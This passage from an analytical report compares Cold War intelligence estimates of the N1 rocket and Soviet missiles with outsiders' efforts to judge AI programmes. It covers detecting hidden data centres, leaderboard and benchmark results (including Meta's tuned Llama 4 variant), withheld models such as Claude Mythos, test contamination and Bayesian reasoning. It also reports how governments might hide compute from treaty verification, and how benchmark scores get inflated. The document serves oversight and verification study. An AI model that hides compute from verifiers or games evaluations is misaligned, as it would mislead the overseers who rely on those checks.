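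Size matters most to whether outsiders can find a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) that outsiders could find most data centres of 10 MW or more if nobody was trying to hide them. A 10 MW site can power about 10,000 H100s and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. The cooling equipment of a 1 MW site looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container.

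The 10 MW limit comes largely from one experiment. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found all those above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that a determined government might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

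Electricity use is harder to disguise than a building. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable power, are visible even in public satellite images. The lines show that a site uses a lot of power, but not what it uses the power for. Records from an electricity company would help, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most businesses do not. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw power steadily, and a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to hand over the records.

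Analysts can also trace chip purchases. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is roughly the most that a hidden cluster could contain. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a data centre needs many other specialised parts, whose suppliers keep records.

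Counting chips to detect a secret site works less well for a country that makes its own. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by about 600,000 chips, several times the number a large secret site would need, so an outsider cannot use them to show that no chips are missing.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a more exotic hiding place. They asked whether a country could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed, where cold water would carry the heat away. A current spreads the heat through a large volume of water, so the surface warms very little:

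temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × speed of current × width of site × depth of mixing)

A site 100 metres wide that releases 200 MW of heat into a sea current of 0.17 metres a second would warm the water by about 0.3 °C, if the heat mixes through the top 10 metres. A thermal satellite would probably not detect the warming, because the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by about that much and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming further. In a calm lake, 150 MW could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which would be easier to detect.

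Sound is only slightly more useful. The transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, but a floating microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the sound, which is usually inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.

The builders would be much easier to detect than the finished site. They would need shipyards able to make pressure-proof hulls, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. They would also need one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay heavy power cables, and monitors can track these ships by their transponders.

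Repairs would be the hardest problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by unplugging and reconnecting a cable. With six times as many chips, faults might come every half hour, and nobody could reach the chips without raising a capsule to the surface. China's newest commercial site of this kind, off Shanghai, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026 and is only partly underwater. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would do better to use a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where staff and deliveries would attract less attention.

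It could also divide the work among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that progress in distributed training, in which distant data centres train one model together, could make violations much harder to detect. Sixteen sites of 9 MW each would use about as much power as 100,000 H100s in one place, and each would be too small for Clymer's program to find reliably, though their owner would still have to obtain all the chips.

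## Demonstrations, test scores and models held back

Outsiders can use a count of a company's chips to estimate the upper limit of what it could have trained, but not how good its models are. They judge quality from demonstrations and test scores, and the developer usually decides which version of a model they see. In April 2025, Meta entered one version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on a public leaderboard and released a different one.

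### Llama 4's place on the leaderboard

On the leaderboard, LMArena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players:

chance that voters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model that leads by 100 points should therefore win about 64 per cent of the votes.

In its launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. This put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The open-weight version that anyone could download was different, and when LMArena ranked it a few days later, it came 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini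 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been available for some time.

A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Gabriel described this one as a version optimised for chat "that also performs well on LMArena", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. LMArena's organisers said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened their rules.

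Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so Meta had probably changed more than the layout of the answers. The drop in rank may also exaggerate the difference in quality, because many good models have similar ratings. Even with a lead of 150 points, voters would prefer the stronger model only 70 per cent of the time.

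The rating of 1417 was real and showed that Meta could make a model that people enjoyed talking to, but it was poor evidence of what a developer would get by downloading Maverick. Careful readers could take a hint from the words "experimental chat version", as they could from DeepSeek's note about its training cost, but Meta's wording was much vaguer. Outsiders could correct the mistake within days because Meta had published the downloadable version. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own service, they would have had more trouble showing that the two versions differed.

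### 100 per cent or 70.3 per cent

A model's score can also depend heavily on the test setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one setup and 70.3 per cent with another.

In March 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for AI models made up of small puzzle games. At each step the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, but no rules or stated goal, so it has to work out both by playing. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people who had never seen the game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. A model scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in that many moves or fewer.

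This standard is higher than it may sound, because the median for each level excludes people who gave up on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the model's predecessor, explains the two setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal connection to the game. The model can carry notes forward but must choose what to record. The "Provider Adapter" setup instead uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. For OpenAI's models, it saves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

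OpenAI had complained in July that the official setup made its models look worse than they were. Its researchers found that the setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of result in September.

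*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup, presumably the adapted one.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
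| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |

Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are correct. The standard score measures how well the model plays when it has to manage its own memory through written notes. Its rivals were tested under the same conditions, so this is the score to use for comparing companies' models, and Fable 5.2 was ahead on it. The adapted score measures how well the model plays with the kind of memory OpenAI gives it in its own products, which makes it the better guide to what OpenAI's customers can do with the model. The leading models are too close to rank when each uses its own adapter, especially as ARC Prize reports a single run instead of an average.

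Both the model and the setup contributed to the 99.9 per cent that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra, less than two months after Sol's official July score of 7.8 per cent. Those two scores come from different columns and are not directly comparable. On the standard setup the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, understates the model's contribution. ("Harness" is another word for the software around a model, and AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly the ability to learn anything a person can.) Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games. These are harder than the hidden games that ARC Prize uses for official scores, and the foundation allows for a difference of up to 15 points. Even with 15 points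 added, Sol would have been more than 45 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

Better software could do even more for the older models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The system scored 99 per cent on the public games with two Anthropic models and 95 per cent with Sol. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the system retried games that went badly with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, and its designers could study the public games beforehand. But a second attempt is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 95 per cent and Sol's 13.3 per cent on the same games. Anyone who took the official scores that month as the limit of what released models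 could do would have badly underestimated them.

A perfect score covers only what the test measures. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result did not show it to be AGI. The games don't test whether a model can work out what a user wants, and users of the later Astra 6.2 complained that it often couldn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most feedback was negative, and that the model struggles with this even though it solves extremely hard problems.

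### Judging Claude Mythos from outside

Meta and OpenAI had released models that outsiders could test, but on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced one, Claude Mythos Preview, that most people could not use. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that releasing it widely would be dangerous. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme that included up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their own software first.

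Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's claims, reports from organisations it had chosen, and a few outside tests. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that officials in several countries met banks to discuss the risk and that the White House considered rules for releasing new models. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told the journal that the model was "a real technical advance" but that the evidence did not justify the reaction. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further and called the affair a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

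The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outside bodies to test the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement over earlier models on individual hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) collected the public evidence. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model may improve at one more than the other.

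The researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks for exploiting flaws into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The ranges overlap, but the researchers concluded that Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws.

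Many people had thought Mythos and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI's researchers found that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Historians of the N1 have a similar problem working out which rocket stood on the pad in a given month. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would barely show. This may also explain why Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version, matched Mythos in outside tests.

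In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos did not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result because its trend depends only on time, so a developer can get ahead of it by building a larger model.

### Did Mythos find more flaws, or did people look harder?

The evidence on finding flaws looked dramatic at first. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But organisations had also begun to search much harder, partly with Anthropic's free credits. Roughly:

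flaws found = effort spent searching × flaws found per unit of effort

An increase of 262 per cent means 3.62 times as many flaws. If the organisations had tripled their effort, they would have found only about 1.2 times as many flaws per unit of effort as before, compared with 3.62 times as many if their effort had stayed the same. Without knowing how much effort they made, nobody can tell from the count how much better Mythos was than earlier models.

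Anthropic's partners were mostly impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said the leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These companies could see things that outsiders could not, but Anthropic had chosen them, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products. Few of the reports compare Mythos with an older model given the same time and money.

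Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI's researchers take this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Curl is also one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left to find. In that case, the result is weak evidence of how Mythos compares with older models on ordinary software.

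The researchers concluded that Mythos was very capable at finding flaws but that its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear. It was better at judging which flaws were serious, and it raised fewer false alarms, which saves a lot of work for the people who check each report.

### What later releases showed

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Outsiders could now test a model of that class, but its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, which limited what they could learn about its hacking ability.

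Rival models gave clearer evidence. If Mythos was seven months ahead in April, models on the earlier trend would have caught up in about November, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the full range. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, one of the tests on which Mythos had improved most. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5 per cent.

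On a broader test called ExploitGym, Willison gives GPT-6 Astra 42.4 per cent and Sol 30.3. These scores are better than they look, because the test's designers think that only 60 to 70 per cent of its tasks are possible. Epoch AI corrects for this by dividing by 65 per cent:

42.4 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 65 per cent of the possible tasks for Astra, and 30.3 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 47 per cent for Sol

Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws therefore holds up well, since within five months a competitor had a model for general release that got full marks on one of the hardest tests of this skill. The later models do not show how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, or how much such a model helps an attacker in practice. In May early users told Axios that people still had to direct the models and check their results, but stronger models followed in the summer and autumn.

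### How far ahead is the unreleased model?

A released model gives only a lower bound on what its developer can do. The developer may have a stronger model in testing, or may get more from the same model by running it with fewer safeguards, better software or more computing power. Treating the lower bound as an estimate repeats the mistake American agencies made in June 1969, when they had not seen an N1 launch and wrote that none had happened.

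Outsiders seldom learn how long a company used a model before releasing it, because companies rarely publish the date when their staff started using it. The known cases range from weeks to months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, but it had models of this class for longer than that before the release, since it had tested at least one earlier version of Mythos before April.

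OpenAI was also using GPT-6 Astra before the public could. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus was already arguing about what the model meant while it was still "a new model that OpenAI is testing internally". The contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) shows that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra has a section on internal deployment, so the company does not hide the practice.

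Even a delay of a few weeks can matter when models improve this fast. Until 2 September, the best official ARC-AGI-3 score for an OpenAI model was Sol's 7.8 per cent. If OpenAI's internal version of Astra was already as good in late August as the one it later released, anyone who judged the company by Sol's score at that time would have underestimated it by 55 points on the standard setup. Public leaderboards don't show such a gap while it exists. ARC Prize sometimes tests models before their release but publishes the results only afterwards, within 30 days.

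Delays also affect estimates of how far one company or country is behind another. If both developers eventually release what they have:

true lag = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose Chinese models appear seven months after American models of the same ability. If American companies wait three months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, the true lag is nine months. If both wait equally long, the lag between releases equals the true lag. Holding back an American model can therefore make Chinese models look closer than they are, while holding back a Chinese model can make them look further behind.

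### Test questions seen in training

A test score is a reliable lower bound only if the model earned it by solving the problems. A model's training text may include the questions and answers of published benchmarks. A model that has seen an answer can repeat it without being able to solve a similar problem. In the simplest case, where the model gets every leaked question right:

score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true ability

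If a model can solve half the questions on a test without having seen them, and a fifth of the test has leaked, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent, which is ten points too high. A weaker model gains more from the same leak because it would have failed more of the leaked questions, so leaks also make models look closer in ability than they are.

Test-makers guard against this by hiding questions. ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks and keeps two other sets back. It uses the "semi-private" set for official scores of commercial models. Because it has to send these questions to the companies' computers, it makes the companies agree not to keep them. It admits that some may still leak over time. It uses the other, fully private set for its competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to that set.

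The foundation also watches the difference between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If models had memorised public questions, they should do much worse on hidden ones. A difference that shrinks over time can mean the hidden questions are leaking too, though a model that has learned to solve both sets would produce the same pattern. Public tasks are also easier than hidden ones in the first version of the benchmark and harder in the third, so the size of the difference means little unless one knows what it would be without memorisation.

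A model can be trained on questions similar to those in a test even when the test questions are hidden. In the older ARC tests, a model receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers, which people see as colours. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that some models matched the numbers to the right colours without being told the code, according to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025). Their training data had evidently included ARC puzzles. This does not prove that they had seen the hidden questions or memorised any answers. But part of their score may have come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle, and they may do worse on unfamiliar kinds.

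Leaked questions probably don't explain the progress since then. Faisal reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's competition, measured on the fully private set of ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. The winning programs are public and can run without an internet connection, so others can check how they work. The 2026 teams had practised on similar puzzles, but so had the teams in 2025.

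## How the cases compare, and how far evidence should move an estimate

Outsiders overestimated some of these programmes and underestimated others.

| Case | What outsiders saw | What some or all of them inferred | Error | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 launch site, 1965 | Buildings nearly as costly as the Saturn V's | A programme costing $10 billion to $18 billion | Probably too high | Nothing fully, though Soviet records show a shortage of money |
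| Rocket on the pad, December 1967 | A giant rocket on an unfinished pad | Probably a mock-up, with a first launch in late 1968 | Right about the object, a few months early about the launch | Russian accounts of the mock-up and the first flight |
| Rocket on the pad, August 1968 | A giant rocket on the pad again | A booster that might soon fly | Probably took the mock-up for a flight vehicle | Russian accounts, which partly conflict |
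| First N1 launch, February 1969 | Support ships leaving their stations | No N1 had flown | Missed both the test and the failure | Later Soviet disclosures |
| DeepSeek-V3, January 2025 | A stated cost of $5.6 million | The price of the whole programme | Too low | DeepSeek's own list of what the figure left out |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Second place for an experimental version | The downloadable model was as good | Too high | The downloadable model's 32nd place |
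| Huawei's chips, 2025 | Probably the capacity of Chinese factories | At most 200,000 AI chips that year | Probably too low | An examination that found foreign parts |
| Xinjiang data centres, July 2025 | Plans for 115,000 banned chips and a building site | China had obtained the chips | Too high | Later figures for the capacity in use |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic's claims and its partners' reports | A large lead in hacking | About right on exploiting flaws, unclear on finding them | Partly, the scores of later models |
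| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | The model could do little better | Too low | Tests with better memory and software |

Most of the overestimates came from outsiders who saw something impressive, such as a huge assembly building or a high place on a leaderboard, and assumed that the rest of the programme matched it. Most of the underestimates left out something outsiders couldn't see, such as a rocket that crashed on empty steppe or the research that came before DeepSeek's final run. Ten cases can't show which kind of error is more common, especially as well-known mistakes are easier to find than accurate estimates that drew little attention.

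### How far should one clue move an estimate?

CIA analysts told Johnson in December 1967 that the rocket was "probably" a mock-up. One clue could have been enough to justify that word. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clue favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = chance of the clue if the rocket is a mock-up ÷ chance of the clue if it is a flight vehicle

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

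Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an analyst starts at even odds between a rocket being a mock-up and a flight vehicle. The rocket is the right size for the launch site. Either would be that size, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, however carefully the analyst measures.

The analyst then notices that the pad is unfinished. Suppose the chance of seeing this is 0.8 if the rocket is a mock-up and 0.1 if it is a flight vehicle. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so even odds become 8 to 1, and the probability of a mock-up rises from 50 to about 89 per cent.

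That result depends heavily on the second number. The pad may have been complete by August 1967, with work continuing only around it. If the chance of seeing such work around a flight vehicle were 0.4, the ratio would be 2 and the probability of a mock-up only 67 per cent. The starting odds matter just as much. An analyst who began by thinking a flight vehicle four times as likely as a mock-up would also end at 67 per cent, even with the ratio of 8.

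Finding a clue and not finding it can move an estimate by very different amounts. Suppose 70 per cent of mock-ups on the pad lack an escape tower, but only 2 per cent of flight vehicles do. Starting from even odds, a missing tower raises the probability of a mock-up to 97 per cent. A tower in place lowers it only to 23 per cent, because 30 per cent of mock-ups have one too.

Failure to detect an event is also evidence that it didn't happen, but often weak evidence. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that American intelligence would miss an N1 that failed soon after lift-off. An analyst who thought a launch as likely as not should then have lowered that probability from 50 to about 38 per cent after detecting nothing. In their June 1969 estimate, the agencies wrote without qualification that flight tests had not begun.

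Ratios can be multiplied only when the clues are independent. If three people independently reported that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, and each report had a ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 8. If all three were repeating one source, the ratio would still be 2.

### A finished data hall

The same method works for a data hall, again with invented probabilities. The analyst starts at even odds between a hall full of working chips and an idle one. The walls, substation and cooling units would look the same in either case, so seeing them leaves the odds even.

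Suppose a satellite picture shows fans turning, or a thermal picture shows heat. If the chance of seeing this is 0.9 for a working hall and 0.05 for an idle one, the ratio is 18 and the probability that the hall is working rises to 95 per cent. If a clear picture shows no such signs, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11, and the probability falls to about 10 per cent.

A picture showing no activity is much less informative if the cooling equipment is out of view, as it is at many of Amazon's data centres. If 30 per cent of working halls of that design show any visible sign, seeing none lowers the probability that a hall is working only to 42 per cent.

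Turning fans are almost no evidence of whose chips are inside or what the owner uses them for. An analyst therefore needs a separate ratio for each question, because a clue that nearly settles one may not change the estimates for the others.

### Where the comparison with the N1 fails

The comparison between the N1 and AI programmes is this report's own. It works best for objects, such as a launch pad or a data hall, that show the scale of a programme but not how well its product works. It is weaker in three other respects.

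Anyone can test an open-weight model directly, and a direct test can outweigh every other clue. Suppose a model solves either 90 per cent or 50 per cent of problems of a certain kind, and testers don't know which. They give it ten new problems and it solves them all. The chance of that is about 0.35 for the stronger model and 0.001 for the weaker one, a ratio of more than 350. No photograph of the N1 could have provided nearly as much evidence about its engines. But if the answers had leaked into the training data, a model of either strength would have solved all ten, and the ratio would be 1.

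The second difference makes AI harder to judge. A rocket has to be launched to show that it works, and an N1 launched in July 1969 left scorch marks that a satellite could photograph a month later. A company can finish training a model and start using it internally without any visible event. The data centre gives off heat both before and after training ends, and a failed run may look the same from outside as a successful one.

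AI also develops faster than the Soviet Moon programme did, so an outsider can correct a mistake sooner than the CIA could, but even a correct estimate goes out of date sooner. The N1 first flew more than fourteen months after CORONA photographed the mock-up, and the agencies normally wrote their full space estimate every other year. If Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones, they have already caught up with the American models described in a year-old estimate, though American models will have improved too.

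### The missile gap

The mistakes about the N1 did the United States little harm. Its earlier mistakes about Soviet missiles were far larger and are a better precedent for harmful overestimation.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first two satellites soon afterwards. Howard Stoertz, who headed the CIA's imagery analysis service, later reviewed the American intelligence estimates in a paper released with the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970). He wrote that in December 1957 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

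US intelligence analysts lowered their missile forecasts over the next two years, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
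| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

For mid-1961 the joint forecast was 35 to 50 times too high.

The analysts had good evidence about the missile because they could monitor its test flights and photograph the test range. They had very little evidence about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were deploying them. Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimates, wrote in a February 1961 briefing note that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers because the evidence was so poor. They gave numbers anyway because the threat was too serious to leave out.

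Analysts could see the size of the N1 programme at Complex J but not how well the rocket would work. The ICBM posed the reverse problem. They knew that the missile worked and assumed that the Soviets would therefore deploy it widely. But crews could not keep it loaded with propellant for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Outsiders who test an open-weight model are in a similar position, since they can't tell from a good score how many chips its maker has.

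Some clues pointed to a smaller programme. In August 1959 an advisory panel found that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since the previous November, although it had expected 20 to 30 by July. The panel rightly gave up the idea of a crash programme, but it still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. By the spring of 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only Tyuratam, the test range.

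Stoertz wrote that the analysts did not take a lack of firm evidence to mean that there were no missiles. This was reasonable while American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. But if the search could not have found the missiles, the analysts could learn nothing from its failure and were left with their starting assumptions. These came largely from Soviet boasts, the shock of the first satellites and America's own limited experience. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence and made more accurate forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, which suggests that the American assumptions caused much of the error.

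The lack of evidence of a large construction effort should have counted for more. American contractors' experience suggested that a large Soviet programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Parkinson and Potter report that CIA analysts could not explain why they saw no sign of such an effort. Air Force officers thought the effort existed but the United States had not found it.

### How CORONA corrected the forecast

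On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and American flights over the Soviet Union ended. The CORONA satellite programme returned its first usable film in August. Its pictures were less sharp than a U-2's but covered far more ground.

The correction took another year, because analysts needed other evidence to interpret the pictures. Test flights in early 1961 revealed two new missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's great ICBM force hardly existed. Analysts saw a simpler type of launch pad at Tyuratam and concluded it was for a new, smaller missile. That summer, CORONA photographs showed similar pads under construction at three places far from the test range. They also showed that many suspected sites were empty.

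In the resulting estimate of September 1961 (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961), the agencies cut their figure for current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. This was still too high, but the United States then had 63 ICBMs deployed, as David notes, so any gap was in America's favour. Their new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, which included the true figure of 91.

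The empty sites mattered because the analysts now knew roughly how much of the country they had searched. They thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, and that a typical new site had eight launchers. At that rate, 200 launchers would have required 25 sites, and a search of half the likely area should have found about twelve. The analysts had only five, confirmed or possible. If each site had an even chance of being in the area they had searched, the probability of finding five or fewer would be about 1 in 500. This is a rough calculation, since the first-generation sites may have had fewer launchers, but it shows why a failed search was much better evidence in September 1961 than in 1960.

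The Air Force's intelligence chief still disagreed, and estimated that there were about 50 launchers in mid-1961. One of his reasons was that aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. But a government with few missiles might behave the same way to hide its weakness, so aggressive policy was poor evidence for either view.

The overestimates did harm, though it is hard to separate their effects from those of the Soviet achievements. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, write that the successes of 1957 led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway. The new estimate of 1961 gave officials their first firm basis in more than seven years for deciding which weapons to buy. Parkinson and Potter say that the controversy led directly to the U-2 flight that the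 Soviets shot down.

### Who gains from a wrong estimate?

In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had begun mass production of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts accepted this as fact. But he had good reason to say it whether or not it was true, because he was trying to pressure the West over Berlin. If a leader would make a claim whether or not it was true, the claim's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

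Secrecy made the boast more effective, because outsiders could not check it. A few years later the same government hid the N1, which really was an enormous programme. A rival may therefore exaggerate one programme and conceal another, or do both with the same one. DeepSeek, for example, had reason to exaggerate how little it spent on training and to conceal how many chips it had.

The people making the estimates have interests too. In the estimate of August 1960, the Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, while the Army and Navy favoured 200. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. The lowest forecast was the most accurate, but the Army and Navy also had interests, so their accuracy doesn't prove that they were more objective.

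A statement deserves more weight if the speaker would have preferred not to make it, as with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was often cheaper to use than its American equivalent.

### Who assesses foreign AI now?

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, does the most visible official work. NIST said the first evaluation of DeepSeek came out of President Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, which was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

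Officials no longer need to wait for a company to publish a model's weights before testing it. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before that deadline. This early testing was less thorough, because the way Moonshot's model was running limited the institutes to a selection of tests. Their overall figure for its hacking ability therefore depends on one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than their figures for other models. They also switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not affect the comparison of what the models could do.

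These tests measure models, not whole programmes. Intelligence agencies can more easily find out what a company is holding back or what its government wants from it, but they publish much less. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. Its job is much broader than judging foreign programmes, and it is unclear how much of its work will involve them.

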